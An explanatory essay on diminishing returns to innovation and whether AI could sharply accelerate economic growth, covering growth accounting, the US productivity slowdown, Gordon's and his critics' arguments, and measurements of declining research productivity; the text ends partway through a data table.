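# Diminishing returns to innovation and whether AI could sharply accelerate economic growth

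## What a sharp acceleration would mean and how growth is measured

Diminishing returns to innovation means that each advance in technology tends to take more research than the one before. This matters because long-run growth in living standards comes far more from better technology than from extra machinery. If advances keep getting harder to find, a country has to keep adding researchers just to keep its growth rate constant, and the supply of people is finite. The economist Charles Jones (2025) calls this the Red Queen theory, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run as fast as she can to stay in one place. Research effort has kept rising, while US growth has stayed at about 2 percent a year.

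AI matters to this argument because AI systems may end up doing the research. Rising output provides more money for laboratories and computers, but it does not lead people to have more children. In rich countries, they have had fewer since the late nineteenth century. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary from a research group that tracks the field, identifies labour as probably the only key input that an economy cannot readily scale up as it grows. Machines that could stand in for researchers would remove that limit. The question is whether AI can still make growth much faster if each advance takes more effort than the last.

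Published views on how much AI could raise growth differ widely. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) states its conclusion in its title. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put roughly even odds on widespread automation and a tenfold rise in growth by the end of the century. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) considers a scenario, based on forecasts by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which the world economy grows 15 percent in 2027 and 30 percent a year from 2028. To compare these views, it helps to know what is growing and for how long.

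### Growth accounting

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year, and GDP per person is the usual proxy for living standards. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. GDP per person equals labour productivity times hours worked per person, so it can rise without any gain in productivity when more of the population takes jobs.

Labour productivity can rise for different reasons. A road crew that swaps its shovels for an excavator moves more earth per hour, even without any new invention. Economists call this rise in capital per hour worked capital deepening. The crew might also get more done with the same equipment, through better technique or organisation. That is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more capital and more labour do not explain. Statisticians cannot observe TFP directly, so they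 calculate its growth by subtracting the contributions of capital and labour from output growth.

The method goes back to a 1957 paper by the economist Robert Solow, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of its handbook of methods, sets out the version behind the official figures. In its simplest form:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital share × capital growth) − (labour share × hours growth)

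The capital share is the fraction of income that goes to the owners of capital, and the labour share is the fraction that goes to workers. The method uses these shares as weights because it assumes competitive markets, in which each unit of an input is paid what the last unit adds to output. If capital earns 40 percent of income, then 1 percent more capital should add about 0.4 percent to output. The method also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles output, which makes the two shares sum to one.

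Suppose output grows by 3.0 percent in a year, capital by 4.0 and hours by 0.5, and the capital share is 0.4. Capital accounts for 0.4 × 4.0 = 1.6 points of the growth and hours for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. That leaves 3.0 − 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.1 percent for TFP. Labour productivity growth is output growth minus hours growth, or 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 percent. Capital deepening accounts for the difference between TFP growth and labour productivity growth, because capital per hour grew by 3.5 percent and 0.4 × 3.5 = 1.4.

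Capital in this example grows faster than output, which can't continue forever, because each extra machine adds less when the number of workers barely grows. If capital grew only as fast as output, the same TFP growth of 1.1 percent would support labour productivity growth of 1.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.8 percent. So an investment boom can push up labour productivity for years without any change in the pace of innovation. When companies are spending heavily on data centres, it is easy to mistake this effect for faster innovation.

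The actual figures for 2025 are similar. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), output in the US private nonfarm business sector grew by 2.6 percent, capital by 2.7 and hours by 0.4. The agency also adjusts labour for a shift towards more skilled and experienced workers, which the simple equation ignores. After that adjustment, TFP grew by 0.8 percent. Labour productivity grew by 2.2 percent, with 0.9 points coming from capital deepening, 0.4 from the change in the workforce and 0.8 from TFP (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). In 2024, TFP had grown by 1.5 percent. The pace of invention presumably did not halve in a year, so a single year of TFP growth, especially a preliminary figure like this one, is weak evidence about technology.

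TFP is also an imperfect measure of technology. It is a residual, so it includes whatever the measured inputs miss, such as better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources from worse firms to better ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also counts software and research and development as capital, so when a company buys AI software and produces more with it, part of the gain is counted as capital deepening rather than TFP. The headline series excludes government, households and nonprofits because statisticians estimate their output mainly from what their workers earn, which leaves little room for productivity growth to appear. The series would therefore barely change if AI doubled the speed of every tax office in the country.

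Growth accounting also doesn't establish what caused the growth. The essay *Draft for comment* recounts that Solow's calculation for the United States from 1909 to 1949 attributed 87.5 percent of the rise in output per worker to technical factors and 12.5 percent to capital. Even this split may understate technology's role, because better technology makes more machines worth buying, and the accounting then attributes the growth from those machines to capital.

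### Higher output and faster growth

Economists say an innovation has a level effect if it makes an economy richer once without permanently raising its growth rate. Innovations that would permanently raise the growth rate may not exist. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* includes a scenario with a level effect, in which AI adds 7 percent to output over ten years, or 0.68 percent a year. From 2036, growth returns to its old trend of 2.07 percent, but the economy stays 7 percent larger than it would otherwise have been.

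If the extra 0.68 percent a year were permanent, which is called a growth effect, the economy would be 7 percent ahead after ten years and 40 percent ahead after fifty, and the gap would keep widening. A permanent boost and one that ends after ten years look identical for the first decade, so nobody could tell from ten good years of GDP data alone which path the economy was on.

A level effect can be large. One argument Erdil and Besiroglu consider is that machines might take over a large share of work within a few years, making growth enormous while output jumps. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a sceptical reply to them, also expects a temporary and possibly dramatic speed-up, after which growth settles somewhat above its old rate. It questions whether growth of 30 percent a year could ever last.

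It is worth seeing how strange 30 percent would be.

| Annual growth | Time for output to double | Output after ten years (start = 1) | Years needed for the same gain at 2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 1.2 | 10 |
| 3 percent | 23 years | 1.3 | 15 |
| 10 percent | 7.3 years | 2.6 | 48 |
| 18 percent | 4.2 years | 5.2 | 84 |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 13.8 | 132 |

Ten years of 30 percent annual growth would equal about 130 years of growth at the usual US rate per person.

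### When the growth rate itself keeps rising

Every row of that table describes exponential growth, in which the growth rate stays constant and so does the doubling time. The growth rate can also rise over time. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in the revised *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, illustrate the difference with robots that build robots. If each robot can build a fixed number of new ones a year, their number grows exponentially. If the robots also get better at building, the growth rate rises, and their number might double in the first year and triple in the second.

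How fast it climbs depends on feedback from output to growth. A simple equation for this is

dY/dt = aYᶜ

where Y is output, dY/dt is the amount it rises per unit of time, a is a constant and c is the strength of the feedback. With c equal to 1, growth is exponential. With c below 1, the growth rate fades towards zero as output rises. With c above 1, output becomes infinite at a finite date. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the same fork for a machine that improves itself: growth in its capability dies away if each step is harder to win than the last, and runs off to infinity if returns are increasing.

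If c = 2, each doubling of output takes half as long as the one before, so output reaches infinity in finite time. If output starts at 1 and initially grows at 2 percent a year, the first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, the next 6.25, and so on, for a total of 50 years. For much of that time, growth doesn't look unusual. It has only reached 4 percent a year after 25 years, and it doesn't pass 30 percent until about three years before the end.

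No real economy could do this, because basic physics forbids it, as Trammell and Korinek (2020) acknowledge in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, the earlier and longer version of their review. They think the possibility worth taking seriously is that growth resembles such a path for a while, until land, energy or something else in short supply limits it. The infinity means that the model has left out something that will matter before the date in question.

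Historical data can support a forecast of either accelerating or steady growth. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that growth in world output first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. A curve fitted to this long record reaches infinity by 2047 if extended. But output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. Davidson gives some weight to both patterns, but trusts the steady one more for the near future because its data are newer and better. That method seems right to me, though neither pattern explains why growth sped up or held steady.

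### Two meanings of "explosive"

The literature uses "explosive" in two senses. Davidson (2021) used it for growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu adopt the same threshold but require world output to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the word for growth that is faster than exponential, whatever the percentage. Because Davidson has used both definitions, his name on a paper does not show which one is meant.

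An economy can fit one meaning without fitting the other. It could grow at a constant 30 percent a year, as in one model by Erdil and Besiroglu in which technology does not improve but the number of cheap digital workers keeps growing. In the 50-year example, the growth rate rises from the first day but stays in single digits for decades.

From here on, a sharp acceleration means output growth of about 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the usual rate for the world economy. Explosive growth means growth whose rate rises so fast that the model's output becomes infinite at a finite date. Trammell and Korinek call this a "Type II growth explosion". In their milder "Type I" explosion, the growth rate also rises without limit, but output is still finite at every date. Robots that get better at building by a constant percentage each year would produce a Type I explosion.

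### Left shoes and right shoes

Growth accounting takes the inputs as given and is of little use for working out what happens when one input grows much faster than the others, as machines might. Economists instead use the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the price of one input falls by 1 percent relative to another, buyers use σ percent more of it relative to the other.

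Trammell and Korinek use left and right shoes as an example of zero elasticity of substitution. Someone with ten left shoes and one right shoe has one pair, and another thousand left shoes would not change that. The elasticity is infinite when two goods are perfect substitutes, such as two brands of identical shoe.

Most inputs lie in between. If the elasticity is below 1, every input is essential and the scarce one limits how far output can rise. At 1 or above, there is no such limit. For example, suppose an economy produces one unit of output from one unit of labour and one of machines, which are equally important. If it had ten times as many machines and the same amount of labour, output would rise to about 1.8 with an elasticity of 0.5, 3.2 with an elasticity of 1, and 5.5 with perfect substitution. Adding more machines could raise output indefinitely in the last two cases, but never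 past 2 in the first.

The elasticity also determines how income is divided between inputs. When it is below one, the input that becomes plentiful earns a smaller share of income, much as households spend a smaller share of their budgets on food now that food is abundant. Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity between labour and capital at no more than one. They see the central question about AI as whether and when it will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own.

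### The steps of the assessment

Judging whether AI could bring a sharp acceleration, and whether growth would then be explosive, takes eight steps:

1. Read the historical slowdown in productivity, keeping TFP apart from capital deepening.
2. Measure whether ideas are getting harder to find, by comparing a technology's growth with the research effort behind it.
3. Work out what diminishing returns imply for long-run growth, using an equation that links new ideas to research effort and to the ideas already found.
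4. Calculate how much of research and production machines would have to take over before growth became explosive.
5. Allow for the tasks that machines do not take over.
6. Work out what falling inference costs add, inference cost being the cost of running a trained AI model to do a piece of work.
7. Check current productivity statistics for an acceleration.
8. Choose measurements on which the rival growth models disagree.

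## Reading the historical slowdown in productivity

Output per person in the United States grew by an average of 1.9 percent a year between 1860 and 2007, according to economist Robert Gordon's *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), the best-known case for pessimism about innovation. That average covers very different periods. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor productivity growth* tracks those since 1948 for the private nonfarm business sector. All figures are percent a year, and the parts don't always sum to the totals because of rounding.

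| Period | TFP | Capital deepening | Workers' skills and experience | Labour productivity (total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–60 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 1960–73 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| 1973–81 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 1981–97 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 1997–2005 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| 2005–18 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 1948–2018 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

TFP grew quickly until the early 1970s, then did not grow at all for eight years. Companies were buying computers throughout the slow period that followed. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, which economists now call the Solow paradox. Gordon cites the economist Daniel Sichel's explanation that computers made up too little of the country's capital in the 1970s and 1980s to affect the national productivity figures.

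Labour productivity grew faster from 1997 to 2005 than it had in the 1960s, and many observers concluded that the internet had permanently raised the growth rate. But growth fell every year from 2002 to 2006 and was already well below its long-run average before the financial crisis began. In *The U.S. productivity slowdown*, Sprague (2021) estimates the output lost since 2005 at $10.9 trillion, or $95,000 per worker. Sprague attributes 65 percent of the fall in labour productivity growth to slower TFP growth and 34 percent to weaker capital deepening.

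### How dates and measures change the story

How large the slowdown appears depends on the years chosen. Averaging the annual figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor productivity growth* gives growth of 2.2 percent a year from 2005 to 2010, so someone looking back in 2011 could have concluded that there was no slowdown. The average is 1.3 percent for 2005 to 2018 and 0.8 percent for 2010 to 2018.

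The years responsible are 2009 and 2010, when labour productivity grew by more than 3 percent. ITIF's *No More Growth?*, a reply to Gordon from a technology think tank, cites them as evidence that computers were still raising productivity. It also complains that people can get any result they want by choosing how to group the years. That complaint is fair, but 2009 is poor evidence for the effect of computers. Amid mass layoffs, employers cut hours by 7.2 percent that year and kept most of their machines, so capital per hour jumped. Sprague attributes 3.2 percentage points of the year's growth to this capital deepening.

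Data revisions can matter too. An older Bureau of Labor Statistics table, *Average annual rate of change of productivity growth in the nonfarm business* sector, put growth from 2005 to 2008 at 1.7 percent a year. The later annual figures for that period average 1.3 percent.

The slowdown also looks different when measured by TFP instead of labour productivity. *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016) reports that labour productivity growth fell from 1.9 percent a year in 2004–10 to 0.7 percent in 2010–14, while TFP growth rose slightly, from 0.4 to 0.6 percent. Labour productivity growth fell because capital per hour, which had been growing by 3.1 percent a year, began to shrink.

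Their longer series also shows that the slowdown depends on which period is treated as normal. TFP grew by 0.5 percent a year from 1978 to 1995, by 1.8 percent from 1995 to 2004, and by 0.5 percent again over the next decade. Growth in the last period was therefore well below its rate during the boom, but the same as before it.

Output per person is the least reliable guide to innovation of the three measures. Women moved into paid work in large numbers between 1965 and 1990, which raised hours per person and hid part of the productivity slowdown. The retirement of the baby boomers has since had the opposite effect. Inside Story, an Australian magazine, reports that US output per person rose by 22 percent from 2000 to 2018, compared with 58 percent over the previous 18 years. Growth did slow, but this comparison exaggerates the change because the earlier period began in a deep recession and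 ended at the top of a boom.

### Gordon's three industrial revolutions

Gordon thinks the fast growth of the twentieth century came from an unusual set of inventions. He divides modern growth into three industrial revolutions. The first, from 1750 to 1830, brought steam engines, cotton spinning and railways. The second, from 1870 to 1900, brought electricity, the internal combustion engine, and running water with indoor plumbing. Its spin-offs, including air conditioning and the interstate highways, were still changing the economy in 1970. The third began with computers around 1960 and culminated in the internet boom of the late 1990s.

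He matches the second and third revolutions to his own figures for economy-wide labour productivity, which grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1891 to 1972, while the second revolution spread, and by 1.4 percent from 1972 to 1996, after its effects had faded. The internet lifted growth to 2.5 percent from 1996 to 2004, but growth then fell to 1.3 percent. So the second revolution supported fast growth for 81 years and the third for eight.

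Gordon compares the internet boom with the earlier slowdown by extending the older productivity trends to 2012. An hour of work that year produced $53.90 of output in 2005 prices. It would have produced $49.60 if growth had continued at its 1972–96 pace, and $83.20 at its 1948–72 pace. The internet boom therefore recovered $4.30 of the $33.60 gap between the two projections, or about 13 percent.

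According to Gordon, later inventions couldn't do as much because many of the biggest improvements can happen only once. In 1885, the average North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water, and running water ended that work permanently. Travel speed rose from that of a horse to that of the Boeing 707 in 1958, and airliners have not become faster since. Homes that used to freeze in winter and swelter in summer now stay at a comfortable temperature all year. The United States went from 75 percent rural to 80 percent urban. Gordon argues that after 1970 most of the remaining improvements were refinements, such as replacing window air conditioners with central ones.

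He makes the point by asking audiences to choose between two options. In the first, they keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, but nothing invented since. In the second, they keep everything up to Facebook and the iPad, but have to carry their water in and their waste out, and use an outhouse even at three in the morning in the rain. People laugh because nearly everyone would choose the first.

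The choice shows that plumbing is very valuable, but not how much it added to growth in any one decade. Running water took about 40 years to spread through American cities, and Gordon compares that whole benefit with ten years of electronics. His examples of one-time change also leave out cost, and an industry that has exhausted one kind of improvement can still find others. ITIF points out that productivity in aviation rose by about 2 percent a year from 1973 to 2001, even though planes flew no faster.

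The dates don't fit perfectly either. Output per person grew slowly from 1906 to 1928, just as electricity, cars and plumbing were reaching millions of urban homes. Gordon calls this a puzzle and suggests that the statistics for those years may be wrong. If they failed to capture the benefits of electric light, they are also an unreliable basis for ranking the industrial revolutions.

### The six headwinds

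The other half of Gordon's paper is about six "headwinds", forces that would hold back American incomes whatever happened to technology. He subtracts their effects from a starting growth rate of 1.8 percent a year, the rate at which output per person grew from 1987 to 2007.

| Headwind | Annual growth left after subtracting it (percent) | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement of the baby boomers | 1.6 | Hours worked per person |
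| Stalled educational attainment | 1.4 | Skills of the workforce |
| Rising inequality | 0.9 | Income of the bottom 99 percent |
| Globalisation | 0.7 | Wages of mid-level workers |
| Energy and environmental costs | 0.5 | Money left for other spending |
| Household and government debt | 0.2 | Consumption after tax and repayments |

The table starts with output per person for the whole country and ends with consumption per person for the bottom 99 percent, so the 0.2 percent figure is not a forecast of economic growth. Gordon also says he chose this figure for "shock value", because it was Britain's growth rate between 1300 and 1700.

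None of the drop from 1.8 to 0.2 percent comes from weaker innovation. Gordon assumes for the exercise that technology keeps advancing as it did in the two decades before 2007, which he considers generous. He restated the argument in 2014, and Reason's *Is U.S. Economic Stagnation Inevitable?* lists the new deductions. Four headwinds take growth from 2.0 to 0.8 percent, and slower innovation removes another 0.6 points. Both versions arrive at 0.2 percent, even though slower innovation accounts for a third of the drop in the second and none in the first, so the figure looks more like a number he worked towards than an estimate.

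ITIF objects that, of Gordon's headwinds, only education could reduce productivity. This is nearly true by definition. When people retire, output per person falls, but the remaining workers produce as much per hour as before. Inequality changes who receives income, and debt changes what people can spend. But Gordon believes that competition from low-wage countries also slows average income growth, so ITIF slightly overstates its case.

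Even Gordon's education headwind is hard to find in the productivity data up to 2018. Skills and experience added 0.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth from 2005 to 2018, slightly more than during the boom. The recession may explain part of that, because average skill rises when employers lay off their least experienced workers. Gordon's claim about schooling needs different evidence from his claim about inventions, and only the claim about inventions concerns diminishing returns to innovation.

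### Cowen's temporary stagnation

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, reached a similar diagnosis a year before Gordon in his book *The Great Stagnation*. He argued that America had grown rich on low-hanging fruit, which *Not So Stagnant*, Reason's review of the book, lists as free land, technological breakthroughs, and clever but uneducated children. The third source shrank as schooling spread. According to figures from the book that Econlib quotes, only 6.4 percent of Americans of high-school age graduated in 1900 and 80 percent did by the late 1960s, a rise that a country can make only once.

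Unlike Gordon, Cowen expects the stagnation to end. In EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Great Stagnation* (2011), he thought growth would improve once new areas of research began to produce results. In TED's *The end of our 50-year stagnation* (2021), he argued that breakthroughs in science and medicine were ending the stagnation. Because he gives no date, his forecast is harder to prove wrong than Gordon's. He also expects AI to have only a modest effect. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) summarises a talk in which he expects human bottlenecks to limit AI's effect to raising growth from about 2 percent to about 2.5 percent.

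### Whether the statistics miss digital output

Productivity growth may not really have slowed after 2005. Search engines, maps and social networks are free to use, so GDP includes little of their value. In a review of Cowen's book for the Cato Institute, the economist David Henderson argues that the internet gives people a large consumer surplus, meaning value beyond what they pay, and that government statistics do not measure it.

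Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calculates how much value the statistics would have to be missing to explain the slowdown. Labour productivity growth fell by 0.381 percentage points a quarter after 2004. Compounded over the 43 quarters to the third quarter of 2015, this gives 1.00381⁴³ = 1.178, so output would have been 17.8 percent higher without the slowdown. Using a broader measure, Syverson settles on a cautious 15 percent, which is $2.7 trillion a year or $8,400 per American. To explain the gap, unmeasured consumer surplus would have to have grown by that amount per person since 2004. A large surplus in 2015 isn't enough, because GDP also excluded consumer surplus before the slowdown.

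Syverson tests that idea in four ways. If growth from digital products were going unmeasured, countries that used or made more of them should show bigger slowdowns. Productivity growth fell in 29 of 30 countries, by 1.2 percentage points on average, but the size of the fall was not clearly related to broadband use or the size of the technology industry. Syverson also updates published estimates of the internet's value to consumers. Most come to less than 5 percent of the missing output. The highest, which values every hour of leisure at the average after-tax wage, is $842 billion, less than a third of the missing output.

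The third test concerns the industries that would have produced the missing output, including computer makers, software publishers and telecoms companies. Their combined real output rose by about $545 billion between 2004 and 2015. To account for the whole gap, they would have needed to produce another $2.7 trillion in uncounted output, about five times their recorded growth.

The last test compares total income with total measured output. If companies were paying workers to make things they then gave away, income should be higher. It is, but the gap opened in 1998, in the middle of the boom, and it reflects high profits rather than wages. Syverson doesn't consider any of these results decisive alone. Together, they imply that mismeasurement could explain at most part of the slowdown.

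Byrne and colleagues instead correct the statistics, in which they find many errors. For example, official price indexes understate how quickly computers and communications equipment improve, and therefore understate output. But such errors distorted the figures more during the boom, when America made more of its own hardware. Domestic production of this equipment fell from 2.9 percent of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5 percent by 2014. Their broadest correction for investment goods adds about 0.5 points a year to labour productivity growth in 1995–2004 but only 0.2 in the following decade, which increases the slowdown from 1.8 points to 2.1.

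The same correction barely affects the slowdown in TFP, because two errors largely cancel. When statisticians understate the quality of a new computer, they undercount both the output of the company that made it and the capital of the company that bought it.

Byrne and colleagues accept that free digital services make people better off. They compare using these services to playing football with one's children, which GDP doesn't count even though it counts the ball. By one estimate, counting these gains as market output would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to business productivity growth, far too little to offset the slowdown. So the slowdown in the market economy is real, even if people's lives improved by more than GDP suggests.

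### The end of the computer boom

John Fernald, who co-wrote that study, calls the slowdown a return to normal. On this view, computers gave the level of productivity a large one-off boost, spread over about a decade. Retailers and their suppliers used them to reduce stock, waste and staff, and offices used them to trim administration. Once a supply chain has been reorganised, the saving stays, but growth from that source stops.

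The industry figures fit this account well. About two-thirds of industries had slower TFP growth after 2004 than in the previous decade, and the drop was especially large in wholesale and retail trade, where computers had helped most. Sprague also finds that computer equipment accounts for 0.8 points of a 2.0-point fall in capital growth. The slowdown began before the financial crisis, which counts against the crisis as the most obvious alternative explanation. The crisis probably made the slowdown worse, since companies short of credit cut back on research and equipment.

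The economist Brad DeLong objects, in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, that the boom years were also the only one of four decades with sustained strong demand. He would attribute 30 to 50 percent of the acceleration to demand. One decade is weak evidence for such a precise estimate. But if DeLong is partly right, policy could have kept some of the boom going, and the return to normal was less inevitable than Fernald suggests.

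### Fewer workers and more services

Dietrich Vollrath, an economist at the University of Houston, argues in *Slow economic growth is a sign of success* (2020) that growth slowed because of things that went right. He points first to smaller families. The baby boomers gave the economy a large, well-educated workforce, then had fewer children and began to retire. The second cause is that as goods became cheaper, people spent more of their money on services, where productivity grows slowly. A factory can double its productivity by making the same laptop with half the labour, but a restaurant that halves its staff gives worse service.

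Clancy's *Maybe There is No Technological Slowdown* gives the full breakdown from Vollrath's book, which attributes none of the slowdown to technology. Growth in output per person fell by 1.25 percentage points, from 2.25 percent a year in the second half of the twentieth century to 1.00 percent in the first two decades of the twenty-first. Slower growth in human capital, which here covers the number of workers and their hours as well as their skills, accounts for 0.80 points. The shift to services accounts for 0.20, slower turnover of firms and jobs for 0.15, and people moving around the country less for 0.10.

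Byrne and colleagues find that the slowdown hardly changes when they hold each industry's weight at its 1987 level. This can be reconciled with Vollrath's estimate for services because the two studies compare different periods. Between 1987 and 2013, the share of output from services and other poorly measured industries rose by about 10 percentage points, and TFP in these industries grew about 2 points a year more slowly than in the rest of the economy. By 2013, the shift should have reduced overall TFP growth by about 0.2 points a year, close to Vollrath's figure. But this effect builds up slowly, so it can't explain a sudden drop around 2005.

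Vollrath's largest item has a different limitation, because most of it concerns how many people work and for how long, and neither enters into output per hour. It can explain why growth in output per person slowed, but little of the fall in labour productivity growth from 3.3 to 1.4 percent. His baseline also averages the fast 1960s with the stagnant 1970s, which makes the later fall in TFP growth look small. Some of the decline in work is also hard to call a success. Inside Story notes that the share of Americans aged 15 to 64 in the workforce fell by more than four percentage points between 2000 and 2020, and retiring baby boomers can't account for much of that.

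### Good ideas that don't spread

Innovation may also have continued at the best companies without reaching the rest of the economy. Sprague reviews work by Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger and colleagues, who found that the productivity gap between leading firms and laggards widened. The leaders still made strong gains, but they hired and expanded less in response than they once had, so less of the economy's work moved to the most productive firms. The researchers estimate that this lowered economy-wide productivity by more than 5 percent. That would be roughly a third of the 17.8 percent shortfall Syverson calculated, although the two calculations use different methods and dates.

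Economists disagree about why it happened. Some suggest that lagging firms have trouble adopting new technology. Decker and colleagues doubt that this is the main reason, because firms move in and out of the leading group too often. Another possible cause is weak competition. Jan De Loecker and colleagues estimate that the average markup of price over cost rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016, and a company that can keep its prices high has less reason to expand when its costs fall. Vollrath argues that rising markups did not lower growth, because activity moved towards high-markup industries whose products are worth more. The timing also fits poorly, since markups began rising in 1980 and productivity boomed in the middle of the rise.

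If slow diffusion caused the slowdown, the remedy is different too. More inventions, whether from people or AI, would do little for an economy that isn't using the ones it already has.

### The optimists' replies

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, Gordon's colleague at Northwestern University, rejects the metaphor of low-hanging fruit, arguing in VoxEU that science builds taller ladders. Better lenses in the 1820s helped lead to the germ theory of disease, and X-ray crystallography, developed in 1912, was crucial to finding the structure of DNA 40 years later. Today's researchers have DNA sequencers and powerful computers, and they can search the world's scientific knowledge in seconds.

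Mokyr also argues that demand for invention never runs out, because each solution creates a new problem. For example, bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, and the artificial fertiliser that prevented famines also polluted the water. This is a good reason to expect research to continue, but a weaker reason to expect growth, because a new antibiotic that replaces one that has stopped working only restores what people already had. His argument that better tools put harder discoveries within reach is stronger, though it leaves open whether the tools are improving faster than the remaining discoveries are getting harder.

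Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who studies information technology, has been Gordon's main opponent in public debate. He has argued that the statistics miss digital benefits, but the evidence is against this as an explanation of the slowdown. The better argument on his side is that the gains are delayed, because companies need years to reorganise around a new technology. The spending involved can even lower measured productivity at first, an effect called the productivity J-curve. *Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?* (Syverson, 2018) lists delay as one of four ways to reconcile impressive technology with poor growth, alongside false hopes, mismeasurement, and gains that a few people capture and then waste effort defending.

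Productivity growth from electricity and the internal combustion engine came in several waves with slowdowns in between, as Syverson pointed out in earlier work. Computers could therefore still bring a second wave after the boom that ended in 2005, though this history does not guarantee one. Sprague quotes Ana Paula Cusolito and William Maloney, who conclude only that such accelerations need not be one-off events.

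### Gordon's forecast and the years to 2019

Gordon forecast in 2006 that output per person would grow by 1.4 percent a year from 2007 to 2027, and he kept that number in his 2012 paper. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *Nonfarm business sector labor productivity grew 1.9 percent in 2019* that output per hour in nonfarm business grew by an average of 1.4 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, compared with 2.1 percent since 1947. The match with Gordon's forecast is a coincidence, because his figure is for output per person in the whole country.

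Gordon's forecast for output per person was too optimistic at first. Reason reports growth of just 0.18 percent a year from 2007 to the third quarter of 2013, and Vollrath puts the average for the first two decades of the century at only 1.0 percent. Gordon had deliberately left the financial crisis out of his forecast, so part of the error doesn't count against his reasoning. His critics did worse. ITIF wrote in November 2012 that the IT revolution was in its infancy, but labour productivity then grew by slightly less than 1 percent a year from 2013 to 2018.

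A correct forecast of slow growth is still weak support for Gordon's explanation, because several other explanations predicted the same thing. Growth in the 2010s would have been slow whether the great inventions were behind us or companies were still learning to use the latest ones. TFP statistics can't separate the two, since they measure how fast technology improved and not how much work went into improving it. Research effort kept rising throughout the slowdown, which makes the slow growth more surprising than it would be if the country had cut back on research.

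## Measuring whether ideas are getting harder to find

Economists usually judge whether innovation is getting harder by comparing how fast a technology improves with how many people are working on it. The best-known study of this kind, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), found that research effort rose sharply in one field after another while growth stayed flat or slowed.

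"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" tests an assumption from a 1990 model by the economist Paul Romer, in which a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate. In that model, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, and a permanent research subsidy permanently raises the growth rate. Neither is true if research productivity falls as technology advances.

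### The calculation

The working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), sets out the method in detail. It has four steps:

1. Choose something that researchers are trying to improve, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the bushels of corn from an acre.
2. Calculate its growth rate, averaging over several years where weather or recessions make the annual figures jump around.
3. Add up the research spending aimed at it and divide by a skilled wage, for which they use the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree. This gives the number of effective researchers.
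4. Divide the growth rate by the number of effective researchers to get research productivity, and see how it changes over time.

The third step matters more than it seems to. Suppose a country with a fixed population grows by 2 percent a year and always spends 3 percent of its income on research. After 35 years its research budget has doubled in real terms, but so have wages, so the budget pays for the same number of people. They still produce 2 percent growth, so research productivity has not changed. Adjusting the budget only for inflation would wrongly suggest that research productivity had halved.

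The chip industry is the simplest example. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows 35 percent a year with continuous compounding. Bloom and colleagues treat that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. They add up research spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, and find that the number of effective researchers rose by a factor of 18.

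Setting the number of researchers in 1971 to 1 gives a research productivity of 35 ÷ 1 = 35 for that year and 35 ÷ 18 = 1.9 for 2014. Doubling chip density therefore took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in the early 1970s, and research productivity had halved roughly every ten years.

### Crops, medicine and the whole economy

The other cases use the same division, with different measures of output and effort. The last column shows how the result changes when research is counted differently. For chips, the alternative count includes only semiconductor research. For crops, it adds research on pesticides and other crop protection. For diseases, it includes all scientific publications, not just clinical trials.

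| Case | Period | Research effort rose by a factor of | Research productivity fell by a factor of | Fall with the other count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 | 8 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 | 12 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23 | 19 | 6 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11 | 4 | 0.6 (a rise) |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 | – |
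| Cancer, all types | 1975–2006 | 14 | 5 | 1.2 |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 16 | 23 | 8 |
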